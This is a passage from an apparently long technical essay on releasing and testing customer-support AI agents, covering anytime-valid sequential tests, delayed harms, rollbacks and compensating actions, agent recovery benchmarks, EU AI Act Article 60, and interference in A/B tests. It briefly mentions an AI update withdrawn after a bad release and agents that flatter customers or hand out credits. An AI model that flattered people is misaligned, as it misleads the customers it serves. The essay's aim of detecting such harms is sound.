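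### Watching without raising false alarms

For harms that the incumbent also causes, the tester needs to know whether the candidate causes more. A standard significance test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if she checks the results once, at a sample size she fixed in advance. During a release, she will check every day and stop at the first bad result, and each check adds another chance of a false alarm from random variation. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% with ten equally spaced checks and about 37% with 100, and it approaches 100% if she keeps checking indefinitely.

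She could avoid this by waiting until the end, but customers would suffer in the meantime. A better solution is a test that remains valid whenever she stops. One kind works like a bet against the candidate's safety. Say the incumbent causes a minor harm to 2% of customers, and the tester wants to know quickly if the candidate's rate is nearer 4%. She starts with a stake of 1. After each customer, she multiplies it by

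- 0.04/0.02 = 2 if the customer suffered the harm,
- 0.96/0.98 ≈ 0.98 if not.

If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1, so the bet is fair. At any lower rate, the tester loses on average. A stake that starts at 1 in a fair or losing game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so she can halt the release when her stake reaches 20. If the candidate is no worse than the incumbent, the chance of halting the release by mistake is at most 5%, however often she looks. Statisticians use the term e-value for the stake at the moment she stops.

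The table shows an invented release.

| Customers so far | Harmed so far | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 4 | 2.2 |
| 150 | 7 | 6.7 |
| 200 | 10 | 20.4 |

The release stops at customer 200. A single test planned for exactly 200 customers would have raised the alarm at eight cases, so being able to check the results at any time requires two more cases here. The stake reaches 20 sooner for a worse candidate, typically after about 65 customers if the true rate is 10%, compared with roughly 400 if it is 4%.

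The guarantee holds if each customer's risk is at most 2% given everything that happened before, even if customers aren't independent. But the 2% has to be right for the current month. If complaints rise for everyone in December, the increase will count against the candidate. The tester can avoid this by comparing the two agents over the same days. If 10% of customers have the candidate and the agents are equally good, each new complaint has a 10% chance of coming from the candidate's group, and she can bet at those odds. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* develops tests for such counts. If she watches five kinds of harm, raising each limit from 20 to 100 keeps the total risk of a false alarm at 5%.

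The same idea produces a confidence sequence, a series of intervals updated with each new customer. She places a separate bet against every possible harm rate and keeps the rates whose stake hasn't reached 20. With 95% probability, all the intervals contain the true rate, so she can stop at any point and report the latest one.

Netflix uses sequential tests in its canary releases. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) reports that these tests have caught bugs and slowdowns, and that software can stop a release automatically. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) applies confidence sequences to a real canary test of a streaming app and finds that statistical adjustment shortens the test. Both papers use measurements from devices that respond within seconds. Tests involving customer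 relationships would take longer, but the statistical guarantee would still hold.

### Harm that shows late

A stopping rule can't react to harm that hasn't appeared yet. Suppose the candidate starts with 100 customers, the company doubles the number every week, and a harm appears four weeks after a customer's first contact. When the first cases appear, 1,600 customers (100 × 2⁴) have been exposed. If the candidate harms 5% of them, the company sees five cases and about 75 more are still to come.

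The same delay makes an absence of reports weaker evidence of safety. Suppose 4,800 customers have used the candidate and none has reported the harm, but only 300 have used it for longer than the delay. The tester should base both her limits and her decision on widening the release on those 300.

In general, exposure grows by a factor of

2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

before the harm shows. Doubling every four weeks instead of every week lowers the factor from 16 to 2, but growing from 100 customers to about 100,000 then takes 40 weeks instead of ten. For a harm that takes six months to appear, such as customers learning to complain for credits, few companies will wait that long at every stage. They can keep the release small for one full period, or look for an early measurement that predicts the harm. Neither protects against a delay that nobody anticipated, which is a good reason to hold back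 a random group of customers even after the wider release.

### What a rollback restores

After an alarm, the company restores the previous model. This step is simple, and OpenAI did it in April 2025 when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o. The company can also restore earlier copies of the agent's memory and of the company's own databases, but other people have worked in the same files since those copies were made.

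Waghmare and Sufi measured this problem with small test files. An agent edited a file, a colleague edited it later, and the researchers then restored the version from before the agent's edit. This removed the agent's mistake, but in all eight cases it also removed the colleague's work. A merge that compared the three versions kept the colleague's work in all four cases where the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the decision to a person in the four where they overlapped. In a similar database test, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added since. The database was then identical to its state before the agent acted, so a check that compared the two states would have passed.

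A rollback can't undo sent messages, payments or lost trust, and it leaves the incumbent to handle customers whose recent dealings were with the candidate. If the candidate promised a customer a credit for next month and the company restores the old memory, the incumbent will tell the customer it has no record of the promise. Before the switch, the tester should list the candidate's open promises and payments and give the list to the incumbent or to staff. Customers the candidate served also shouldn't return to the comparison group, because their histories now include the candidate.

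### Compensating actions

The company needs compensating actions, such as refunds, for the effects that a rollback leaves behind. In 1987 the database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed running a long operation as a "saga", a series of small steps, each with a compensating step that a program can run if a later one fails. An agent that books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car would cancel the hotel and then the flight. It usually has to work backwards, because later steps can depend on earlier ones.

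Compensation doesn't fully restore the earlier situation. The airline may keep a fee, the refund may take a week, and the customer remembers the confusion. A company should know what harm will remain after compensation before it gives the agent permission to act.

Several recent systems add checkpoints or compensation to agents. *POLAR* (2026) describes two of them. SagaLLM (2025) plans compensating actions while it builds a workflow and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS works in short sections, each with a checkpoint. Its undo agent keeps a list of executed actions and uses a severity score to decide whether to reverse a section.

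*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) leaves less of the recovery to a language model. The software logs every tool call. After a failure, it tries again and then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it goes backwards through the log and runs the compensation for each call, passing along details such as the booking reference. On complex problems, RAC needed 1.5 to 8 times less time and text than recovery planned by a language model. But if RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Waghmare and Sufi instead treat unknown tools as irreversible, which is much safer in a live release.

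Another approach is to delay the effects of the agent's actions. In *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the agent changes a private copy of the files, while outgoing messages and requests wait in a queue. At the end of the task, the system checks everything together and either releases it all or discards it. In 45 risky test workflows, ordinary execution let through a forbidden effect every time, existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. Across five test sequences, the median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent resumed correctly in all 15 checks. A support agent's refund or final email can be delayed this way, but the conversation itself can't, because the customer has to receive a question before answering it.

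### How often agents recover

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) report the best measurements of recovery in *UndoBench*. They ran each task twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault. In the main test, a service made the requested change but its confirmation never arrived, so the agent couldn't tell whether to try again. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of tasks when there was no fault, but recovered from the fault in only 46.7% of the cases they could normally complete. When agents simply tried again, 53.3% of runs produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge.

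Better models didn't solve the problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed 79.2% of the tasks normally, but with simple retries they recovered from the fault in only 21.5% of the cases they could otherwise handle. Recovery depended heavily on when the fault occurred, as the table shows for these two models on four workflows. An idempotency key is a label on a request that lets a service recognise and ignore a repeat.

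| Method | Fault before the change | Fault partway through | Fault after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Try again with an idempotency key | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Check the service, then try again | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

Keys helped little here because many of the services ignored them. When Sah and colleagues made every service in all 12 workflows recognise them, recovery after a lost confirmation rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, and the duplicates disappeared. The sample is small, and the differences between methods that rely on ordinary services are statistically uncertain, but a rise of 64 points is hard to attribute to chance. So before a release, a company probably gains more from asking which of its suppliers recognise repeated requests than from choosing a more capable model.

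Sah and colleagues didn't run a checkpoint method across the benchmark, partly because nobody can take a snapshot of a remote payment service. Their tests also measure recovery from a technical fault that the agent is told about. Nobody has yet measured how well a company can repair the harm when an agent confidently makes a promise that someone questions six weeks later.

### Actions that nobody can safely try

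Irreversible mistakes limit what any testing can achieve. Two worlds could be identical except for the effect of one action that the agent has never taken. In one world the action is safe and gains G, and in the other it is an irreversible trap that loses L. The records are the same in both worlds until the agent tries the action, so it must try it with the same probability q in both. On average, it then misses out on (1 − q) × G in the safe world and loses q × L in the other. Avoiding the trap for certain requires q = 0 and discovering the gain for certain requires q = 1, so no agent can guarantee both, however intelligent it is. Copies of the agent don't help if the trap is in a customer's reaction or in a system that nobody can copy.

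Even a small constant risk of catastrophe adds up over many decisions. An agent that avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999 at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study learners that try to maximise their chance of avoiding catastrophe across all steps and may ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, in general, a learner either keeps asking the mentor forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

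They also prove that if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn by standard methods, the learner can ask less and less often while its expected shortfall compared with the mentor approaches zero. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to settings where an action can change the situation permanently and there is no reset. Their learner applies what it has learned in one situation to similar ones, and both its total shortfall and its number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps. If the questions grew with the square root of the steps, for example, there would be 100 in the first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in the first million.

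Another approach is for the agent to avoid states it can't reliably leave. Waghmare and Sufi cite *Leave no Trace*, a 2017 paper by Eysenbach and colleagues, in which an agent can do this because it also learns how to get back to its starting point. The method suits a robot in a room better than an agent that writes to customers.

For a company, the theory supports sending unfamiliar and irreversible cases to experienced staff, and asking them less often as similar cases accumulate. But the guarantee depends on the mentor's knowledge, and a support manager may not know that customers who often receive credits will learn to complain. It also depends on whether similar situations can safely be treated alike.

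### Article 60 of the EU AI Act

The European Union now sets legal conditions on some limited releases. The AI Act generally doesn't cover research and testing before a system reaches the market, but it does cover tests in real-world conditions. Article 60 sets rules for such tests of high-risk systems when they take place outside regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised programmes. These rules will usually cover an agent that screens job applicants but not a shop's support agent. The rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*, more than a year before most duties for high-risk systems begin.

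The current text is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act. The provider must get the national authority's approval for a testing plan. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules this out. A test may last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. Qualified people must oversee it, and the provider must report serious incidents, then reduce the danger at once or suspend the test. The provider is also liable for damage under the ordinary rules.

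Participants normally have to give informed consent, and they may withdraw at any time without giving a reason. These rules protect them but limit the evidence, because people who agree to a test can differ from those who refuse, and those who leave early may be the ones the agent treated worst.

Article 60 also requires that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. Participants must be told beforehand how to request this. The requirement suits a system that makes recommendations, such as rejecting a job applicant, better than it suits an agent that acts. An employer can reopen a rejected application, but the applicant may have taken another job by then, and the Act doesn't specify whether the reversal has to cover such consequences. Under a cautious reading, an agent under test would need a person's approval for any R3 or R4 action.

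The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), extends Article 60 to more products. It also adds Article 60a, which lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in a further group of products that now includes machinery. Article 60a adopts most of the conditions in Article 60, including consent and the time limit, but not the one on reversibility. Product-specific rules may supply that condition. If they don't, it is missing for machinery, where mistakes can be among the hardest to undo.

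## Randomised tests when treatments leave traces

A limited release can show that a candidate does no frequent harm, but the company also wants to know whether it does better than the incumbent. Testers usually find out with an A/B test. They randomly assign each customer to one of the two agents, run both agents during the same weeks, and compare average outcomes such as retention. Because the assignment is random, the two groups start out alike, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the agents.

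The company wants to know how a world in which everyone has the candidate would differ from one in which everyone has the incumbent, but an A/B test creates neither world. The test measures this difference only if there is no interference and each treatment comes in a single version. Statisticians call these two conditions the stable unit treatment value assumption. Agents that share a memory can violate both, because the incumbent's customers then no longer get the agent they would have had without the test.

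### Choosing what to randomise

The "unit" is whatever the random draw assigns. For a support agent it could be a single reply or a whole city.

| Unit | What the test can measure | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | The customer's immediate reaction to a reply | Both agents write parts of one conversation |
| Session | Whether the agent solves the problem | Earlier sessions with the other agent |
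| Customer | Retention, habits, yearly profit | Customers who talk to each other, or a shared memory |
| Company account | The same, including effects among colleagues | Few independent units |
| Market | Effects through shared staff, stock or reputation | Very few units, and local events |

Larger units contain more of an action's effects, but a company has fewer of them to randomise. A business with 10,000 customers who each write 96 messages a year can randomise 960,000 turns in that year. If the customers belong to 200 client firms in five cities, it can randomise only 200 accounts or five markets. The sensible choice is the smallest unit that contains the effects the company cares about. Randomising turns is probably fine for a new prompt that only corrects spelling, but a prompt that changes when the agent grants credits calls for randomising customers or larger units.

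### What each test recovers in the credit example

Suppose the candidate always grants a credit and the incumbent never does. In the earlier two-contact example, the yearly profit from a customer was 100 with no credit, 90 with a credit at the first contact only, 110 with one at the second only, and 95 with both.

A customer-level test gives each customer one agent for the whole year, so it recovers the −5 that the company would get by switching.

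A contact-level test draws an agent separately at each contact, so with a fair coin all four histories are equally common. If the tester compares yearly profits by the second contact, she gets the +7.5 calculated earlier. If she compares them by the first contact, she gets

(90 + 95)/2 − (100 + 110)/2 = −12.5.

A tester who looks only at the second contact recommends the candidate. The two effects add up to −5, so in principle the contact-level test can also give the right answer, but only if the tester follows every customer to the end of the year after both contacts. Contact-level tests usually stop measuring much sooner and miss any part of the −12.5 that arises later. The sum is also exact only for two contacts. With three or more, it can leave out some of the ways credits combine.

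She could instead keep only the customers who got the same agent every time. With two contacts each, she would keep half of her 10,000 customers, but with ten she would keep only one in 512, or about 20. To compare two agents over a long relationship, she would need far fewer customers if she randomly assigned each one to a single agent from the start.

### Randomising repeated decisions

Randomising each contact separately is still useful for improving an agent's individual decisions, and medicine has developed two designs for this. In a micro-randomised trial, a phone app might randomise, several times a day for weeks, whether it prompts someone to take a walk. Researchers then count the person's steps over the next half hour. Each participant is randomised hundreds of times, so a trial with few participants can detect a small immediate effect.

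The result is an average over the histories that the trial produced. If the app sends a prompt at half of opportunities, the trial measures the effect on people who are used to that many prompts. People who get one every time may learn to ignore them. The tester can check for this by comparing the effect after many recent prompts with the effect after few. This comparison is fair because the earlier prompts were also randomised, provided she classifies people by what the app sent and not by how they responded.

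A sequential multiple-assignment trial randomises less often and compares whole decision rules. Suppose a company randomly assigns 400 customers with a complaint to receive either an apology or a credit. It then randomly assigns those who are still dissatisfied to either a credit or a call from a member of staff. The trial therefore contains four policies, such as apologising first and then granting a credit if the customer is still dissatisfied.

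Say that 200 customers get the apology. It satisfies 120 of them, and 108 of those stay with the company. Of the 80 who are still dissatisfied, 40 get a credit, and 28 of those stay. Simply pooling the customers whose treatment fits the policy gives 136/160 = 85% retention. That is too high, because the second draw sent half of the dissatisfied customers elsewhere. Each of the remaining 40 has to count twice:

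(108 + 2 × 28) / (120 + 2 × 40) = 82%.

In the credit example, a trial that randomises at both contacts would find the best sequence, which is a credit at the second contact only. A test of "always" against "never" can't find it. But each policy in the larger trial gets only part of the sample, and the number of policies grows quickly with each added decision. A company can realistically test two or three decisions this way, and it has to pick them in advance.

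### Traces of earlier tests

Companies run one test after another on the same customers, who may still be reacting to the last one. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, 2012) describes this problem at Microsoft's search engine Bing, which divided users into fixed groups called buckets and reused them for later experiments. One experiment showed surprising effects on measures unrelated to the change under test, and many of the effects vanished when the team repeated it with more users.

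To see how long such effects last, the team first ran a seven-day A/A test, which compares two sets of buckets that get the same treatment. It then ran an experiment on them for 47 days, switched it off, and kept watching. The difference in sessions per user took until about the third week to fade. In another case, a bug had given one group a very bad experience, and after three months those users still hadn't fully returned to their earlier level. If a new test had used the same buckets during that time, the leftover difference would have looked like an effect of the new change.

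The remedy is to draw new groups for every experiment, so that people with a bad history end up in both groups. The tester can also run an A/A test immediately, by applying the new draw to last week's data and checking that the groups were alike before the experiment began. But each experiment then needs its own control group.

Drawing new random groups for each test balances the traces of earlier tests between the groups but doesn't remove them. If a tenth of customers distrust all support agents because of last spring's test, about a tenth of each new group will distrust them too. The comparison is fair, but it measures the candidate agent's effect on a partly distrustful population. An agent's memory adds another trace, because its notes on those customers may describe how they behaved during the failed test.

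Customers can also switch agents during a test, for instance by opening a second account. If 10% of each group deal with the other agent, a true difference of 4 points will be measured as about 3.2. The tester should still count these customers in the group they were randomly assigned to. Removing them would undo the randomisation, because annoyed customers are probably the most likely to try another account.

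### Two agents with one memory

In the limited release, the candidate had its own memory so that its mistakes couldn't reach other customers. A/B tests need the same separation for a different reason. Two recommendation algorithms under test often learn from one pool of user data, so each benefits from what the other's users reveal. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this problem symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*.

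An experiment on a large recommender assigned whole countries to one of two algorithms. The new algorithm promoted recently published content. Users in control countries, which kept the old algorithm, also engaged more with that content if their country's tastes had overlapped strongly with those of treated countries before the test. The old algorithm had apparently learned from the new one's users, which makes the two look more alike than they are.

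Sharing data between the algorithms being compared can even reverse the result of a test. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) studies algorithms that repeatedly choose among options of unknown quality. A greedy algorithm always picks the option with the best record so far. On its own, it can get stuck on a poor option, and its losses grow in proportion to time. When it shares data with an algorithm that also tries other options, its total losses stay below a fixed limit because the other algorithm does the exploring. The greedy algorithm therefore looks better in the test but performs worse once it runs alone. The test still ranks the two algorithms correctly if the worse one's fault is that it explores too much.

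A support agent can benefit from another agent's work in the same way. For example, the incumbent might ask customers why a delivery failed and store the answers, while the candidate only reads them. The candidate saves time and knows just as much, as long as the incumbent keeps asking. Li and colleagues suggest checking whether overall performance gets worse as the apparent winner receives more traffic, which fits a staged release. The table shows hypothetical shares of problems solved.

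| Candidate's share of customers | Candidate | Incumbent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 80% | 80.2% |
| 50% | 77% | 75% | 76.0% |
| 90% | 67% | 65% | 66.8% |

The candidate leads by 2 points at every stage, yet the company does worse the more it uses the candidate. The theory behind this check covers simple choice algorithms, not language models, and a decline could also have another cause, such as a difficult season. But the check needs no extra data, because a company that widens a release in stages already has these figures.

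Separate memories remove the sharing but create a smaller bias. An agent with 10% of the customers collects a tenth of the notes and may look worse only for that reason. Brennan and colleagues describe a partial solution in which the candidate gets 10% of customers, the incumbent gets a separate 10% with its own memory, and the other 80% are left out of the comparison. Both memories then grow at the same rate, but both agents still know less than they would after a full release, so the test remains unfair to whichever gains more from a large memory.

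### Notes inherited from the incumbent

A candidate usually inherits the incumbent's notes on each customer, which can help. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that coding agents did better with memories from other models than with none, though their own memories worked best. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) gave other models the notes that GPT-6-Astra had written while controlling a simulated robot. Explicit lessons carried over, but GPT-6-Astra's unstated habits didn't. For example, it always closed the gripper fully on an object it had lifted, so it never wrote down the need to do so. A support agent that always checks the delivery address may likewise leave no note about checking it.

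In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) measured the effect of inheritance by testing every combination of the model that writes the notes and the model that reads them. They used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| | Llama answers | Qwen answers |
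|---|---|---|
| Llama wrote the notes | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen wrote the notes | 47.5% | 47.2% |

If a company upgrades from Llama to Qwen and Qwen inherits Llama's notes, accuracy falls from 37.6% to 33.9%, and the upgrade looks like a mistake. If Qwen writes its own notes from the same histories, accuracy rises to 47.2%. Most of that gain comes from the notes, since Llama answers about as well as Qwen when both use Qwen's notes. When the models instead filled in a fixed set of fields, Qwen led by about 14 points regardless of which model had filled them in. The models are far weaker than those now on sale, and the fields suited the questions well, so the figures won't apply to a modern support agent. But they do show that which agent scores higher can depend on whose notes the agents use.

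A tester can find this out in a live test by randomly assigning customers to four groups, one for each combination of the two agents and two kinds of memory. The retention rates here are invented.

| | Inherited memory | Fresh memory |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 80% | 76% |
| Candidate | 78% | 81% |

If the company replaces the agent and keeps the notes, it loses 2 points (78 − 80). If it replaces both, it gains 1 point (81 − 80). If both agents start with fresh memory, the candidate wins by 5 points (81 − 76). An ordinary A/B test with inherited notes would have shown only the loss of 2. The difference between the two agent comparisons, 5 − (−2) = 7, measures how much more the old notes help the incumbent than the candidate. Its standard error is twice that of the overall difference between the agents, so the tester needs four times as many customers to estimate it as precisely.

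"Fresh" can mean an empty memory or one that each agent has rebuilt from old conversations. With an empty memory, customers have to repeat themselves, and the first months mostly show how fast each agent learns. Rebuilding is closer to what a company would do in a real upgrade, but it's only possible if the company has kept the conversations. Goyal and Ray tried to repair inherited notes using only the notes, and in none of the 48 cases did the new model reach 90% of the accuracy it had with its own notes. With the original histories, Qwen succeeded in 34 cases, at a typical cost of about $0.76. Llama succeeded in none, because it ran out of output space before finishing.

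The groups also have to differ in nothing except the agent and the memory, which is harder than it sounds. Son, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, list what went wrong in their own tests of a system with and without memory:

- The system stored its reasoning but never read it, so both versions ran without memory.
- In a later run, all 100 test questions already had a stored answer from earlier runs.
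- A correction to the software that reads the answers reached only one version, which produced an apparent gain of 37 points. With the correction in both, the gain was 1 point.
- The version with memory always ran first, while the servers became about 3.5 times slower over several days.

After the corrections, memory raised accuracy by 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 4.6. Son and colleagues don't conclude that memory is useless. They had to erase the memory between runs to keep the runs independent, and because the questions were unrelated, the system found a stored item similar enough to retrieve for only 24% of them. A tester needs returning customers, since new customers with unrelated problems will reveal little about memory, and she should check the logs to confirm that the agent retrieves its notes.

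### Randomising whole accounts

If colleagues at a client firm compare their experiences, the candidate's effect on one can spread to another. The tester can keep this inside the unit by giving everyone in an account the same agent, a method known as cluster randomisation. It costs precision, because people in one firm resemble each other. With m customers per account and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the variance of the result grows by the same factor as for linked attacks in a red-team campaign:

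1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9

for 50 customers per account and a correlation of 0.1. A test with 10,000 customers in 200 accounts is then worth about 1,700 independent customers. Adding customers to the same accounts hardly helps. Fifty customers in an account count for 8.5 independent ones, 500 count for 9.8, and no number counts for more than 10. The tester needs more accounts.

Whether randomising by account is worthwhile depends on how much the effects spread between customers. Suppose the candidate would raise retention by 4 points from about 80%, but half of the gain also reaches colleagues who have the incumbent, so a customer-level test shows a difference of only 2 points. With 10,000 customers, that test has a standard error of about 0.8 points and a typical error, including the missing 2 points, of about 2.2. The account-level test avoids this bias but has a standard error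 of about 1.9, so the two tests are about equally accurate. With 40,000 customers in 800 accounts, the typical error is 2.0 points for the customer-level test and 1.0 for the account-level test. Large companies therefore have more reason to randomise by account, because a larger sample reduces chance error but not bias.

Accounts work as clusters only if a treatment's effects stay within each account. Customers with different employers may still meet in a forum, in which case the company has to guess the groups from past behaviour. Any links it misses will make the comparison less accurate, because effects can spread between the groups being compared.

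### Competition for shared staff and stock

Customers who never communicate can still affect each other by using the same limited resource. If the candidate passes more cases to human staff, the incumbent's customers wait longer. The candidate's results in the A/B test then include the benefit of the extra staff time, while part of the resulting delay appears in the incumbent's results.

*Markovian Interference in Experiments* (Farias, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposes a correction that needs no change to the random draw. Its simplest example is a rental-home market. Suppose there is one home. In each period when it is free, a customer arrives with probability 0.5, and an arriving customer books with probability 0.5 under the old system and 0.6 under the new one. An occupied home becomes free with probability 0.5 per period. Using only the new system would raise bookings from 0.167 to 0.188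 per period, a gain of 0.021. An A/B test with a fair coin shows a gain of 0.032, about 55% too much, because it doesn't account for each extra booking making the home unavailable to other customers.

Farias and colleagues' estimator, Differences-in-Q's, credits each action with everything that follows it, relative to the average, not just the immediate result. With these figures, each booking prevents about 0.35 of a later one, so it adds a net 0.65. The corrected gain is 0.032 × 0.65 = 0.021, which is correct to three decimal places. The remaining error shrinks with the square of the change's effect on the system, so the method works best for small changes. Off-policy evaluation can avoid the bias entirely, but they prove that its variance can be exponentially larger.

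The method also works in practice. In *Correcting for Interference in Experiments*, Farias, Li and colleagues (2023) built it into the test platform of Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, where video creators compete for viewers' time. The method reduced mean squared error by 99% compared with the best existing alternatives. *Experimentation for Different Scheduling Policies on Queues* (2026) adapts it to waiting lines, the version a support company would need for its staff.

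The correction works only if the tester can observe the state that links the customers, such as the number of free homes or the length of the queue, and the system settles quickly after a disturbance. A queue meets both conditions, so the correction can remove the effects of busy staff from a test. It can't remove the effects of a broken promise, because the tester can't observe a customer's trust, which is also slow to recover.

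### Switching everyone back and forth

When customers are so connected that no division into groups works, the tester can run a switchback test, which gives everyone the same agent at any one time and alternates between the two agents. Farm researchers used this method in the 1930s to compare diets for dairy cows. Cows differ greatly in how much milk they give, so the researchers compared each cow with herself on different diets. Ride-hailing companies now use switchback tests to test prices across a whole city.

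The danger is carryover, since the first hours under the new agent still reflect what the old one did. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, assume that an action stops affecting outcomes after a fixed number of periods, m. The estimate then uses only periods in which the treatment was the same as in the previous m periods. If a coin toss chooses the treatment, frequent tosses leave few such periods, while rare tosses leave few independent comparisons. The schedule with the smallest worst-case error has a fair coin toss about every m periods, with first and last blocks twice that length. For 12 periods and a carryover of two, the tosses come at the start of periods 1, 5, 7 and 9.

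The estimate depends on m, the number of periods that carryover is assumed to last. In one simulation by Bojinov and colleagues, a treatment adds 1 to the outcome in the current period and in each of the next two, so permanent use adds 3. Assuming one period of carryover gives an estimate of 2. Assuming three gives a correct but noisier estimate, so it is safer to set m too high than too low. Bojinov and colleagues also propose testing m by running the experiment with two different values, on separate units or far apart in time. If the results differ by more than chance, the smaller value was too low.

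Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, allow carryover that never fully ends, provided it fades by at least a constant proportion in each period. They recommend a washout, which means discarding the data just after each switch. In a simulation with slow fading, none of the 95% confidence intervals calculated without a washout contained the true effect. With a washout, 93% to 95% contained the true effect for the remaining periods. In a simulated ride-hailing service that could switch treatments every 4,000 seconds, discarding the first 800 seconds reduced the bias from 2.64 to 0.56. They also describe an estimator that discards less data. When random assignment selects the same treatment twice in a row, no washout is needed, so the estimator keeps those data and gives them extra weight.

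It is reasonable to assume that effects fade for cars in a city, because drivers finish their trips and new passengers arrive, but they fade much more slowly for customers. If the effect of a bad contact halves every two weeks, it takes almost nine weeks to fall below 5% of its original size. Adding two weeks of measurement makes each block about 11 weeks long, so fewer than five fit in a year. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) points out that regular cycles and other simultaneous experiments also affect the result. With so few blocks, a single holiday season can determine the experiment's outcome.

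Some effects don't fade. Hu and Wager state that their assumption excludes cases where early actions have effects that "accumulate or persist". That describes an agent's stored notes and a customer's lost trust fairly well. Suppose each month with the candidate adds 3 to that month's profit per customer but lowers profit in every later month by 1, permanently. If a fair coin picks the agent each month, past damage lowers profit equally in both agents' months on average, so the test shows an average gain of 3. But a full year with the candidate would add 12 × 3 = 36 and subtract 0 + 1 + … + 11 = 66, an average loss of 2.5 per month. A washout doesn't help, because the damage is just as large after it.

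The tester can stop memories passing from one agent to the other by giving each its own memory store and freezing that store while the other agent is in charge. The tester cannot do the same with customers' memories. Freezing also leaves gaps in what each agent knows, so on its return it may ask about a complaint that the other resolved last week.

Some companies try a compromise in which half of the customers have the incumbent first and then the candidate, and the other half have the reverse order. It seems fair because both agents go first equally often. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that combining the two halves gives the average effect only if the average carryover is the same in both orders. Write τ for the true effect in one period, c_I for what the incumbent's period adds to the next, and c_C for what the candidate's adds. The combined estimate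 is

τ + ½ (c_I − c_C).

If the candidate lowers the next month's profit by 8 and the incumbent leaves no trace, the candidate looks 4 better than it is, because the loss appears in months when the incumbent is in charge. The design is therefore biased towards whichever agent leaves customers in a worse state. A company that suspects such damage can analyse the first period alone, as an ordinary customer-level test.

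### Field experiments with customer-facing agents

Two experiments that randomised employees at the Chinese retailer Alibaba are among the largest published tests of AI in customer service. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), 5,940 recently hired service workers either did or didn't get an AI assistant for four weeks in early 2024, and handled about 2.56 million chats. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) tested an AI that dealt with customers more directly, and covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats from 15 to 31 August 2024. Workers in the treated group supervised an AI agent that handled the suitable chats, while those in the control group handled all chats themselves.

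Randomising by worker makes sense for studying how AI changes people's work, and it keeps a worker's newly learned habits out of the comparison group. It also makes the effective sample smaller than the number of chats suggests. The August experiment has over 1,000 chats per worker. Even if the correlation between chats by the same worker is only 0.01, clustering multiplies the variance of the estimate by 11.5, so the 680,676 chats provide about as much information as 59,000 independent ones.

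For the customers, though, these are closer to session-level tests. Someone who wrote twice in August could reach a supervised AI agent the first time and an unassisted person the second, so the experiment can't separate their long-run effects. Seventeen days would also be too short to see customers change their habits or leave. In both cases, Alibaba gave the system to all its workers the day after the experiment ended, so no comparison group remained for measuring later effects.

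## Estimating long-run effects from short tests

Randomised tests like Alibaba's end within weeks, but over the course of a year customers learn what an agent will give them, tire of it, come to depend on it, or leave. A test that ends before these changes happen can measure the agent's short-run effect correctly and still lead the company to choose the wrong agent.

### How often short and long effects differ

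*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants' tests typically last between three days and three months, and most participants thought that effects rarely change sign afterwards. In 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

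In the known reversals, lower-quality content drew more attention at first and less later. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some of the signals that keep low-quality posts, such as clickbait, out of feeds. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube did the opposite and demoted videos it classed as trashy. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group. An agent that flatters customers or hands out credits is closer to these cases than to most of Netflix's tests, so the 95% is probably too optimistic for it. Two months is also much shorter than a customer relationship.

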